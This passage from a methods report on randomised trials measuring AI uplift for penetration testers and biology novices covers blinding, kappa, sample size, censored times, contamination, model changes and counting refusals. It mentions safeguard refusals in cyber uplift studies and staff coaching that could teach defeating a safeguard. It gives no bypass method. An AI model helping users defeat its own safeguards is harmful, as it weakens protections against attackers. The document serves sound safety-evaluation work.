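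The experts who judge the findings should not know who had AI, because those who distrust AI may mark its users down and enthusiasts may mark them up. The recognisable style of some AI-written reports can reveal who had it, so a research assistant can rewrite every claim in a standard format and remove references to the tool before the experts see the claims. Rating each distinct flaw only once also helps, since the flaw then earns the same points whoever found it.

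At least two experts should rate severity independently, so that the researchers can measure how far the ratings depend on the rater. The percentage of matching ratings is misleading on its own because two people will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Suppose two experts each sort 100 findings into "serious" and "minor". Both choose "serious" for 70 and both choose "minor" for 10. They disagree about the other 20, and each expert calls 10 of those serious. Their observed agreement is 80%. But each of them labels 80% of the findings serious, so if they had handed out their labels at random, both would have chosen "serious" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and "minor" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Chance agreement is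 therefore 68%:

> κ = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

This is a weak result, even though the pair agreed on four findings out of five. The two experts who rated findings for Yu and colleagues agreed much more closely, giving 115 of 128 findings the same rating on a five-level severity scale, with a kappa of 0.859. This shows they applied the scale consistently, although two experts can share a mistaken view of what is serious. The kappa also covers only the severity ratings, not the earlier decisions about which claims to accept, and those decisions had a large effect on the study's result too.

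Researchers should calculate kappa before the experts discuss their disagreements, since discussion makes the ratings more similar. They can then resolve the disagreements. In this case, a third expert reviewed each one, and the group decided by discussion and majority vote.

### How weights can reverse a ranking

Once the experts have agreed on severity, the researchers have to decide how many minor flaws are worth one critical flaw. Yu and colleagues gave 8 points for a critical finding, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for purely informational. On this scale, four low-severity flaws are worth as much as complete control of a machine. Many clients would disagree, and a steeper scale can change which group comes out ahead. These are invented averages for two groups of testers:

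| | Critical | High | Medium | Low | Score at 8/5/3/2 | Score at 30/10/3/1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 23 | 71 |
| With AI | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 33 | 62 |

With the same findings, AI raises the average score by 10 points on the flatter scale and lowers it by 9 on the steeper one. Neither scale is correct in general, because the value of a critical flaw depends on the client. Researchers should therefore set the weights before the trial, publish the number of findings at each severity level, and check whether other reasonable weights would change the conclusion. Yu and colleagues reported more findings in the AI group at every severity level, so the AI group would have the higher average score under any set of positive weights.

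### Why feeling faster is not enough

Asking people how much time AI saved them is the cheapest way to measure time savings, but someone who has just finished a task with AI can only guess how long it would have taken without it.

METR's 2025 trial with software developers showed that people can misjudge how AI affects their speed. Becker and colleagues asked 16 experienced developers to list real tasks from large open-source projects, on which they had worked for an average of five years. The developers predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether AI was allowed for each task, so nobody could redefine a task to suit the tool. Across 246 tasks, the developers predicted that AI would cut completion time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Outside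 experts were even further off. Economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

The developers in this trial also reported their own hours. But they only had to recall how long a finished task took, which is easier than imagining how long it would have taken under other conditions. The researchers then compared the conditions.

The slowdown result is now dated, because most of the developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have surpassed. The gap between felt and measured speed is still a reason to distrust self-reports, and recent surveys give others. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The same people's median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were lower, ranging from 1.4 to 2 times depending on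 the wording of the question. A researcher might use AI to build in an hour a data display that would otherwise have taken a week, but the display adds little value if the project didn't need one. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. In a review of a risk report by Anthropic, METR (2026) found that a survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

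Questionnaires can't replace measuring the work, but they can help explain a result, for instance by showing why some participants stopped using a tool.

Measuring time has become harder. METR's follow-up trial, whose recruitment problems were described earlier, covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Its confidence intervals were wide, running from a 38% reduction in completion time to a 9% increase for returning developers, and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for new ones. METR believes developers probably gained more speed from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it considers these data very weak evidence of how much. Besides the missing developers and tasks, some participants worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Others produced work of different quality in the two conditions or left tasks unfinished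 when they couldn't use AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks assigned to the condition without AI.

METR responded by considering several new designs, including shorter and better-paid experiments, assigning each developer to one condition for all tasks, and giving everyone the same task. It piloted the last of these in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up, as much as possible, a program that fine-tunes an AI model (trains it further for a particular purpose). METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, an older model, so nobody had to work without AI. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The design can't measure the total effect of AI, but it avoids several of the earlier problems. Participants can't withhold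 tasks, the clock counts human working time, and scores are less likely to hit a ceiling because the program can always run a little faster. A penetration-testing trial could similarly record each tester's severity points hour by hour and compare how long each group takes to reach the same total.

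## Assigning participants, setting the sample size and analysing the results

METR's main trials with developers allowed or banned AI task by task, whereas its fixed-task pilot gave each person one model for the whole session. Security researchers face a similar choice, which determines how many skilled testers they need. That number can easily be more than anyone can recruit.

### Parallel groups

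In the simplest design, researchers randomly assign each person to work either with or without the AI tool for the whole trial. Because nobody does both, nothing a person learns from the tool can improve their own unaided result.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* to test whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people to eight weeks of web access with or without AI models. An independent statistician drew the groups using random numbers from a public source, at a time registered in advance, so nobody could repeat the draw until it gave a convenient result.

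In a small trial, random assignment can put most of the strong testers in one group. For trials with fewer than 500 people, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends randomising in blocks within levels of skill and AI experience. For example, researchers might take senior testers four at a time and randomly choose two to receive the tool.

### Matched pairs

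Matching, which Yu and colleagues used for their 40 penetration testers, takes this further by randomising within pairs of similar people.

The four invented testers from the start of the report illustrate the advantage of pairing. Without the tool, Ana finds 2 flaws, Dev 4, Ben 5 and Carla 9. If the researchers pair Ana with Dev and Ben with Carla, and one tester in each pair gets the tool, only four assignments are possible. Their estimates are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, which still average 2, the true effect. Pairing rules out the two most misleading estimates, which are −1 when both weaker testers get the tool and 5 when both stronger testers get it.

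Researchers don't know how participants would perform unaided, so they match them on something that predicts it. Yu and colleagues took into account participants' experience with both testing and AI. The better the predictor, the more matching helps. However, if one person drops out, the researchers lose the comparison for that pair.

The analysis should also use the pairs. Yu and colleagues applied a sign test, which counts the pairs in which the person with AI did better. In 18 of the 20 pairs, that person had both the higher score and more findings. If AI made no difference, each pair would be like a coin toss, and 20 tosses would give a split at least that uneven only about 4 times in 10,000. The test ignores the size of each gap, so one brilliant tester can't determine the result.

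### Crossover

In a crossover trial, half the participants use AI on the first day and work without it on the second, and the other half do the reverse. Each participant needs a different task on the second day.

*The Effect of Noise on Software Engineers' Performance* (2018) describes two experiments with this structure. All participants did the same two tasks in the same order, with a 30-minute break between them. One group did the first task in noise and the second in normal conditions, and the other group did the reverse. If the second task was harder, it was harder for both groups, so it did not favour either condition.

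A crossover needs far fewer people than a parallel trial because each person supplies two results, and comparing them removes differences in ability between people. If ρ is the correlation between a person's scores on the two tasks, a crossover needs about (1 − ρ) ÷ 2 times as many people as a parallel trial. With a correlation of 0.6, 20 testers in a crossover would give the same precision as 100 in a parallel trial. If each task takes a day, the crossover would take 40 tester-days instead of 100.

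However, this calculation assumes that using AI on the first day doesn't affect unaided work on the second. Suppose testers score 10 points without AI, AI adds 4, and everyone scores 2 points more on the second day because they have settled in.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI on day 1 only | 14 | 12 |
| AI on day 2 only | 10 | 16 |

The average is 15 with AI and 11 without it, so the estimate is 4, which is correct. The 2 points of learning cancel out because each condition comes second for half the people.

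Now suppose that the testers who used AI on day 1 remember the techniques it showed them, which raises their unaided score on day 2 from 12 to 15. The unaided average rises to 12.5, and the estimated effect falls to 2.5. Statisticians call this carry-over. Carry-over could also make the estimate too high, for instance if people who have just lost access to an agent stop trying.

Drug trials deal with carry-over by waiting for the first drug to leave the body. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Frattini, Fucci and Vegas, 2024) points out that people would have to unlearn a skill to achieve the same effect. Statistical analysis can't fully solve the problem if there are only two groups. In the example, AI users lead by 4 points on day 1 and by only 1 on day 2. Carry-over would explain this, but so would a second task on which AI is less useful, and the data can't distinguish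 the two explanations.

*Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) proposes randomising everyone again before the second period, so that some people have AI on both days and some on neither. Researchers can then measure carry-over directly by taking the people who work unaided on day 2 and comparing those who had AI on day 1 with those who didn't. This gives up some of the savings in participants. More elaborate statistical models exist, but many of those in *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials* (2024) require the analyst to specify in advance what form the carry-over takes.

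Researchers often neglect carry-over. Frattini and colleagues reviewed 67 crossover experiments in software engineering, with a median of 21 participants, and found that only about 3% included it in the analysis. Matched pairs are safer for comparing an agent with no AI, because testers are likely to learn from the agent. A crossover is more suitable for comparing two similar assistants.

### Randomising tasks within a person

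Researchers can also give each person many tasks and randomly choose which ones they do with AI, as METR did in its study of developers. This works best when tasks are short and separate. In one shift, an analyst could sort 40 alerts with an AI assistant and 40 without, but few penetration testers could spare ten days to attack ten networks.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used this design to measure how much a coding agent speeds up reproducing published research results. Five of the researchers acted as participants. Each attempted ten papers in a random order, five with the agent and five without. Two or three people attempted each of the 20 papers, at least one with the agent and at least one without, so the analysis could separate the difficulty of a paper from the speed of the person attempting it. Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times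 as long as those with it.

A random order stops practice or tiredness from systematically favouring one condition, but what participants learn with the assistant can still carry over to their unaided work. For example, an analyst who learns from the assistant how to recognise a malicious script may recognise the next one without help.

### How many people a trial needs

Before recruiting, researchers decide what size of effect they want to be able to detect. They also choose two error rates. A 5% two-sided test means that if the tool has no effect, there is a 5% chance of a statistically significant result in one direction or the other. Power of 80% means that if the effect is as large as assumed, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting it. For an outcome such as breaking into a network or failing to, the approximate number of people in each group is:

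> n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected success rates without and with the tool. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% two-sided test, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. Suppose 30% of testers succeed unaided and the researchers want to detect a rise to 48%:

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.30 × 0.70 + 0.48 × 0.52] ÷ 0.18² ≈ 111

To detect a rise to only 35%, they would need far more:

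> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65] ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,372

The number grows so quickly because the formula divides by the square of the difference. If each session lasts a day, the smaller trial takes 222 tester-days and the larger one about 2,700. At an invented rate of $1,000 a day, paying the participants alone would cost $222,000 for the smaller trial and about $2.7 million for the larger one.

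The trial by Yu and colleagues had 20 people per group. At that size, a trial of this kind has 80% power only if the success rate rises from 30% to about 70%. A smaller effect might still reach significance by luck, but the estimate would then be too high, because only an observed gap of roughly 30 percentage points or more is significant. If the true effect is 18 points, every significant estimate in the right direction will exaggerate it by at least two-thirds.

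The sample size calculation also depends on guesses about the success rates. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of people with it to complete the main sequence of laboratory tasks. They calculated that they needed about 75 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference with a one-sided test, which tests only for a benefit. Only 6.6% succeeded without AI and 5.2% with it. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

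Researchers who can't recruit more experts can get more information from each one, for example by giving partial credit for intermediate steps. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, almost nobody finished the full sequence, but the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 recorded intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who fails an early step usually misses the later ones too. Researchers can also adjust for pre-test scores. If these have a correlation of 0.6 with final scores, the trial needs about 36% fewer people. Several teams can also use the same task and publish their data in a form that lets others combine the results.

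### When the session ends before the work does

In timed tasks, some people won't finish. Leaving them out and comparing the average times of those who do can make a helpful tool look harmful.

Suppose two groups of five equally skilled testers have eight hours to break into a network, and AI cuts the time each tester needs by a third.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hours each tester would need | 3, 4.5, 9, 10.5, 15 | 2, 3, 6, 7, 10 |
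| Testers who finish within 8 hours | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Average time of those who finish | 3.75 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Average time, counting everyone else as 8 hours | 6.3 hours | 5.2 hours |

Among the testers who finish, those with AI seem to be 45 minutes slower on average, because AI has enabled two slower testers to finish. Random assignment made the full groups comparable, but the finishers in each group are not comparable when AI affects who finishes. The RAND trial's speed figures for hackers cover only people who completed a challenge, so they could have the same error.

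Researchers can solve this by treating an unfinished time as censored, meaning they know only that it exceeds eight hours. They can then plot a survival curve, which shows the percentage of people still working at each moment. In the example, the curve for testers without AI drops to 60% after four and a half hours and stays there, while the curve for those with AI falls to 20% by hour seven. The usual technique, the Kaplan–Meier method, can also include someone whose computer breaks after five hours by counting her until then. It assumes that people's reasons for stopping early are unrelated to their progress, which is false for someone who gives up in frustration.

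The area under the curve up to the time limit is called the restricted mean time. When everyone either finishes or reaches the limit, it equals the average in the last row of the table. By this measure, AI saves an average of 1.1 hours within the eight-hour limit. The true average saving is 2.8 hours, but researchers who stop watching after eight hours can't measure that without guessing how long the unfinished participants would have taken. Using restricted mean time, Hong and colleagues estimated that people with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, even though AI had no detectable effect on completion of the main sequence.

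Nadgir and colleagues set a three-hour limit, which people reached in 5 of the 25 sessions without the agent and in none of the sessions with it. They counted those five as if they had succeeded at exactly three hours, so, as they note, the true ratio is probably higher than 2.11.

### Several tasks per person

When each person does several tasks, that person's results aren't independent. If 20 testers each attempt five tasks, all in the same condition, a strong tester will tend to do well on all five. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.5, the 100 results estimate the group's average about as precisely as 100 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 33 results from different people. Treating them as 100 independent results will overstate the precision.

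A mixed model deals with this by estimating the separate contributions to each result:

> result = overall average + effect of AI + person's ability + task's difficulty + effect of task order + chance

The model should also allow the effect of AI to vary between people. Otherwise, if two enthusiasts benefit greatly over many tasks, the result can look like strong evidence about testers in general. Frattini and colleagues recommend mixed models for crossover trials, and these models can also include a term for carry-over.

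Nadgir and colleagues used a similar model and adjusted its margin of error because their 50 sessions came from only five people. Their published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.8 for the ratio of 2.11. Adding more papers would show more about how the agent performs on different papers, but any generalisation to other people would still be based on only five.

### Several outcomes

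If researchers test ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level and the tool affects none of them, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear significant. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing one main outcome in advance.

If several outcomes matter equally, a Holm correction limits the risk of any false positive to 5%. The researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest. (A p-value is the probability, if the tool had no effect, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed.) With four outcomes, they compare the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 4, the next with 0.05 ÷ 3, then 0.05 ÷ 2 and 0.05, and stop at the first that exceeds its limit. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.200, the first two pass because they are below their limits of 0.0125 and 0.0167. The third fails because it exceeds 0.025, although it would have passed the 0.05 limit that applies to a single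 outcome.

Yu and colleagues used this correction for scores and numbers of findings, and both differences remained significant. Hong and colleagues did not correct the results for individual laboratory tasks, arguing that each task tests a distinct skill. This is reasonable for a reader who cares about one particular skill, but a reader who searches the results for any skill that AI improves is more likely to be misled by chance.

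### Whether novices gain more than experts

Finding out whether AI helps novices more than experts requires testing the difference between the two effects. Researchers often test each group separately instead, and wrongly conclude that AI helps only novices because only their result is significant. Suppose AI raises novices' success rate by 20 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 5 to 35, and experts' by 10 points, with an interval from −5 to 25. Only the novices' result is significant, but the difference between the two effects is 10 points, with an interval from about −11 to 31, so the trial doesn't show who gains more.

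To find out whether AI helps novices more than experts, or the reverse, researchers have to estimate the difference between the two effects, which statisticians call an interaction. They are then comparing four groups instead of two, each half as large, so the margin of error doubles. Halving it again takes four times as many people. If a trial needs 222 people to detect an 18-point effect, it needs about 890 to detect an 18-point difference between novices' and experts' gains, and about 3,600 to detect a 9-point difference. Few trials of security professionals could be that large, so claims about which skill level gains most will usually have to rely on very large differences or on combined results from several trials.

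### Reading a result that isn't significant

Suppose 6 of 20 testers succeed without AI and 9 of 20 succeed with it. The difference of 15 points isn't significant, but that doesn't show that AI is no help. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −15 to +45 points, so the data are reasonably compatible with either serious harm or a large benefit. If researchers instead tested 1,000 people per group and found success rates of 30% and 31%, the interval would run from about −3 to +5 points. That difference isn't significant either, but the result is good evidence that any effect is small. Researchers can test this formally by deciding in advance how small an effect would be unimportant, as in equivalence and non-inferiority tests.

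The main result from Hong and colleagues resembles that of the smaller trial. People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to complete the sequence, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Since 6.6% of people succeeded without AI, this interval corresponds to success rates with AI from under 2% to about 17%. By contrast, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based tasks, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Even the bottom of that interval is a large benefit. The two results are compatible because laboratory work requires practical skills that computer-based tasks don't.

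### How much evidence to demand

*Principles and Guidelines* contains 33 guidelines for AI evaluation trials. They cover whether a trial measures the right outcome, whether the tool caused the difference, how widely the result applies, whether the statistics support it, and whether other people can check the work. The most contentious recommendation is to require a p-value below 0.005, not the usual 0.05, for new claims about what AI causes. *Principles and Guidelines* argues that the field is young, researchers have many ways to analyse their data, and an early false result could set a bad precedent. It would accept a weaker threshold for direct replications and for registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research, as the paper acknowledges.

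*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) argues for nearly the opposite approach. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees without laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed the procedure, compared with one of the five with only the internet. The researchers concluded that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They recommend keeping detailed records of where people make mistakes and how they use the AI, and they argue that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer.

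Detailed observation revealed things that a test would have missed. While preparing the study, the researchers noticed that one version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. A developer can act on that information. However, observation alone can't show whether a difference of three successes to one is due to the AI or to luck. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

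Variation between people is also a weak reason to abandon testing. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, testers' scores varied enormously and the best came from someone without AI, yet the AI group's advantage was far too consistent to attribute to chance. Variation makes small effects hard to detect, and the width of the confidence interval shows how hard. But developers who promise to add safeguards when uplift passes a threshold must eventually decide whether it has.

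Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a different rule for sample size. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up on the AI after a failure, the rule is to put at least 100 people in the AI group, to observe successes that happen about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no such success. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 300 people, so this rule still requires large samples.

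The stricter threshold does reduce false claims. Suppose researchers test 100 tools, of which 20 work. With 80% power and a threshold of 0.05, they will detect about 16 of the 20. About 4 of the 80 useless tools will also pass, so one in five positive results will be wrong. With a threshold of 0.005 and the same power, about one in 40 positive results will be wrong.

Maintaining that power for the rise from 30% to 48% requires about 189 people per group instead of 111. If the researchers can recruit only 111 per group, their chance of detecting the effect falls from 80% to about 50%. Large effects can still meet the threshold in small trials, as they did for Yu and colleagues and for Nadgir and colleagues, whose p-value was 0.0018. But with five people per group, no result could meet it, because the p-value would be 0.008 even if everyone with AI succeeded and everyone without it failed.

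Any fixed threshold can also exaggerate small differences between results. When Hong and colleagues analysed success at growing cells, the p-value was 0.059 for all participants and 0.025 for only those who had attended regularly. Only the second result meets the usual threshold of 0.05, although the estimated benefit was almost the same, with success 1.25 times as likely in the first analysis and 1.28 times in the second. *Principles and Guidelines* itself recommends describing evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong instead of as significant or not.

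The right threshold therefore depends on which error would do more damage. A vendor that wants to claim its assistant is proven to improve penetration testing should meet the 0.005 standard, because a false claim would mislead buyers. A developer deciding whether to restrict a model that may help attackers shouldn't wait for evidence that strong. If a small trial gives an interval that includes a dangerous level of uplift, the developer has good reason to keep its safeguards in place while it runs a larger trial.

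## Running the study without spoiling the comparison

Several problems can arise between recruitment and the final dataset. One is contamination, in which people assigned to work without AI secretly use it. Suppose 30% of testers can break into a network unaided and 50% can with an assistant, a true effect of 20 percentage points. If a quarter of the unaided group secretly use the assistant and benefit as much as anyone else, that group's success rate rises to 35% and the measured effect falls to 15 points. Recruiting ten times as many people would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be 5 points too low.

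### What practitioners say goes wrong

Published uplift studies often don't report these problems, so Paskov and colleagues asked people who had run such studies. In July and August 2025 they approached 53 researchers and interviewed 16. Fourteen of those interviewed worked at American institutions, and only one worked at an AI company. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, which ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Seven of the studies examined how much AI could help an attacker in the worst case.

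From the transcripts, the team identified nine challenges and nine solutions. They also judged how specific each challenge is to language models.

| Challenge | Specific to language models? | Main solution proposed |
|---|---|---|
| The model changes during the study | Yes | Fixed model versions, guaranteed by the provider |
| Choosing what the comparison group may use | Partly: usual remedies fall short | Shared conventions for comparison groups |
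| Unequal and changing skill with AI | Partly: usual remedies fall short | Screening, training and balanced groups |
| Contamination, and participants sharing AI's help | Partly: usual remedies fall short | Monitoring, separation and site blocking |
| Expectancy: people's beliefs about AI affect their results | Partly: usual remedies fall short | Adjusting the analysis afterwards |
| Tasks cover only some routes to a goal | No, but AI makes it worse | Shared libraries of tasks |
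| Recruiting the right people | No, but AI makes it worse | Studying staged product launches |
| Secrecy limits what researchers can report | No, but AI makes it worse | Advisory boards, with more detail for trusted readers |
| Applying results to later models | No, but AI makes it worse | Shared conventions for reference points |

The remaining solution is to use AI agents in place of human participants in pilots, to find badly designed tasks cheaply. The ratings are the team's own judgement, but the reasoning is easy to follow. One interviewee pointed out that people in a drug trial who don't receive the drug probably can't get it elsewhere, whereas anyone can open a chatbot.

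Staged launches could be especially useful for studying professionals, who are hard to recruit. If a security firm can introduce an assistant to only 50 analysts a month, it could choose the order at random and compare analysts who have the assistant with those still waiting. Colleagues talk to each other, so the firm should assign whole teams or offices together.

### Before anyone learns their group

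Some testers will leave if they learn they must work without AI. If they leave after assignment, the unaided group loses its keenest AI users and no longer resembles the other group. Researchers should ask everyone to agree to either condition before assignment, then report withdrawals by group, because this problem shows up as more withdrawals from the unaided group. *Principles and Guidelines* also suggests offering the unaided group access to AI after the study, which is fairer and may persuade some people to stay.

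Differences in skill with AI also make the comparison less fair. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, asked more than 2,000 registrants about their experience with language models. The researchers then tried to balance this experience across three groups. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't teach beginners to use the models well.

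Training can raise everyone to a minimum level of skill. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that training only the AI group may also teach them about the test's subject, which would inflate the measured effect of AI. In a hacking study, for example, a lesson on asking an agent to scan a network also teaches participants about scanning networks. Researchers can avoid this by training both groups and using unrelated examples, such as sorting a shop's sales records.

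A short qualifying task then shows whether the training worked. Each person could have 20 minutes to get the agent to repair a broken script and to spot a mistake planted in its answer. Those who fail can practice more or leave the study, but the extra practice and departures must happen before people are assigned to groups, so that they affect both groups equally. If people leave, the result applies only to those who could pass.

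Even trained people may use the tool badly. Practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* said participants often used AI less than researchers expected, while others relied on it so heavily that they forgot they could also search the web. The set-up can also discourage use. In the pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues, volunteers complained that the AI interrupted them with too many questions and that the camera was hard to position. Researchers can count prompts per hour to see who barely used the tool, then hold short interviews afterwards to find out why.

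### Keeping AI out of the unaided group

AI can reach the unaided group by several routes, and each leaves different traces.

| Route | Possible sign | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers in a search engine | AI summaries visible in screen recordings | A search service without them |
| AI features in code editors and security tools | Connections to the vendor's AI service | Supplied software with these features off |
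| A phone or second laptop | A long pause, then a complete script typed without errors | A supervised room with phones locked away |
| A model running on the participant's own computer | Heavy processor use but no network traffic | Supplied computers |
| AI use between sessions | Sudden progress overnight | A single session, or a new target each day |
| Tips from someone in the AI group | The same unusual commands in both groups | Separate schedules and workplaces |

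Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested giving participants restricted Chromebooks and blocking AI sites across the network. Network logs are a useful check because they show attempts to reach an AI service, including attempts a tool made without the participant noticing. But they don't cover what someone did on a phone using mobile data. A log with no such attempts is therefore good evidence only if the researchers running the study also controlled the room and the equipment.

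Some AI help is almost impossible to remove from the comparison group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that researchers have tried to limit comparison groups to online resources like those available in 2023, but AI has since written some of the pages in ordinary search results. A study that allows web search should describe its comparison as "the web as it is now", not as a world without AI.

Hidden traps can catch automated tools in some online studies. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) put a button on each task page that people couldn't see but a browser agent could detect. It also hid keywords in the pages and later searched participants' conversations for them. These traps would work less well with penetration testers, who routinely read the code behind a page and could find the hidden items themselves.

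No technical check catches all AI use, so researchers should also ask participants whether they used it. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that they favoured an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to using AI without penalty. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers about collecting data from people, recommends recording which tool someone used, what help it gave, and how much they relied on it. These details matter because asking a chatbot one quick question affects the comparison less than having an agent do the whole attack.

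The safer main analysis keeps everyone, including rule-breakers, in the group they were assigned to, which estimates the effect of access to AI. Some practitioners would instead remove rule-breakers, but this can introduce a new bias. If the people who cheat are mostly those who got stuck, removing them leaves the stronger testers in the unaided group and makes AI look less useful. Researchers can also report the result without the rule-breakers as a check, or apply a statistical correction.

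### When the model changes

A provider can alter a model or its filters without telling anyone. One interviewee working on a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that the same model was refusing many more requests than when the study team designed the experiment. The study team could no longer get the earlier version.

Suppose an assistant helps each tester make six more findings in the first half of a study, but only two more in the second half, after the provider adds a filter. The average gain will be four, which is wrong for both versions. The comparison is still fair if researchers test both groups throughout the study, but it estimates the effect of a changing product. If the provider introduces the filter gradually, some participants will also have a better tool than others on the same day.

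The best protection is a model that can't change, such as one downloaded to the researchers' own computers or a fixed version that the provider promises to keep available. The software around the model also needs to stay fixed, since coding agents often update themselves. Yu and colleagues reported using version 2.1.278 of Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

A provider may change its filters without changing the model's version number, so researchers should record the date and time of every session. They can also send the same test prompts each morning, repeating each one several times because a model's answers vary. If refusals suddenly double, researchers can pause the trial and contact the provider. If the old version is no longer available, they should report results from before and after the change separately.

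### Counting refusals

Refusals affected half of the AI users in the RAND trial. But Scale Labs, which helped run the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, reported that refusals did not appear to matter much in that study. Researchers therefore can't assume that refusals will be harmless or that they will make the tool useless.

The rule for counting refusals should cover outright refusals, partial answers, and answers that are safe but useless. Researchers should measure lost time from the refused request until the participant gets a usable answer or moves on. A tester who loses 40 minutes of an eight-hour session loses a twelfth of her working time. The provider may also suspend an account because the activity looks like a real attack, so researchers should clear the study with the provider in advance.

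Staff should never help participants get around the assistant's refusals. If a researcher suggests a better wording to one participant, that participant's result partly measures the researcher's skill, and the others haven't had the same help. The researcher has also taught someone to defeat a safeguard. Staff can repair a broken connection, but they should give everyone the same scripted reply to questions about refusals. If the study calls for a version of the assistant with fewer safeguards, the whole AI group should have it from the start.

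### Expectations, pay and effort

Participants know whether they have AI. Those without it may feel they have already lost and give up early, while those with a new agent may work harder because they expect to succeed. Either reaction widens the gap between the groups, even if the agent's answers are useless. The gap can also shrink if unaided testers work especially hard to prove that they don't need AI.

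*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* varied what 162 people read about a chatbot separately from the model behind it, and found that their ratings reflected expectations more than performance. The study measured opinions rather than results on a security task, but a tester who expects an agent to excel may check its claims less carefully.

Participants will know whether they are using AI, but researchers can hide which model it is. In a study comparing two models, researchers can run both behind the same unlabelled interface and ask participants at the end to guess which one they used. If the guesses are no better than chance, the blinding probably worked. When the comparison is between AI and no AI, *Principles and Guidelines* recommends giving the unaided group the same interface with the AI features disabled. This prevents the effect of a better interface from being mistaken for the effect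 of AI, but it doesn't address the unaided group's disappointment at not getting AI.

Researchers can hide who had AI from the people who analyse the results as well as from those who score them. Hong and colleagues called their biology trial "investigator-blinded", which means that participants may know their group but investigators don't. Blinding investigators can't undo a change in how hard participants worked.

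Whether researchers should try to remove the effect of participants' expectations depends on the decision the study is meant to inform. An employer may not care whether an assistant works through better advice or better morale, as long as the benefit lasts, but a developer who wants to know what the model itself contributes does.

Yu and colleagues paid all 40 participants the same 1,000 yuan, about $150, on completion. Flat pay gives people little reason to cheat, but also little reason to persist through hours of difficult work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends an hourly rate suited to participants' skills plus bonuses for reaching milestones, because real attackers are often highly motivated. However, if AI makes the milestones easier to reach, the AI group will earn more, which gives the unaided group more reason to cheat. One solution is to give bonuses to the best quarter of each group,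 so that people compete only with others in the same condition. The amnesty will work only if people who admit to cheating are allowed to keep their pay.

Researchers can use logs to check whether effort differed between the groups. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends recording active and idle time, prompts and revisions. Idle time needs careful interpretation in security work, because a tester who isn't typing may be watching an agent attack a server. If unaided testers stop after five hours and assisted ones continue for eight, the study should report the difference in hours alongside the difference in results. Simply adjusting for the extra hours could hide a real benefit. Aguirre and colleagues suspect that AI gave novices some of their motivation to continue, which would make their persistence part of the uplift.

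### Permission, isolation and dangerous results

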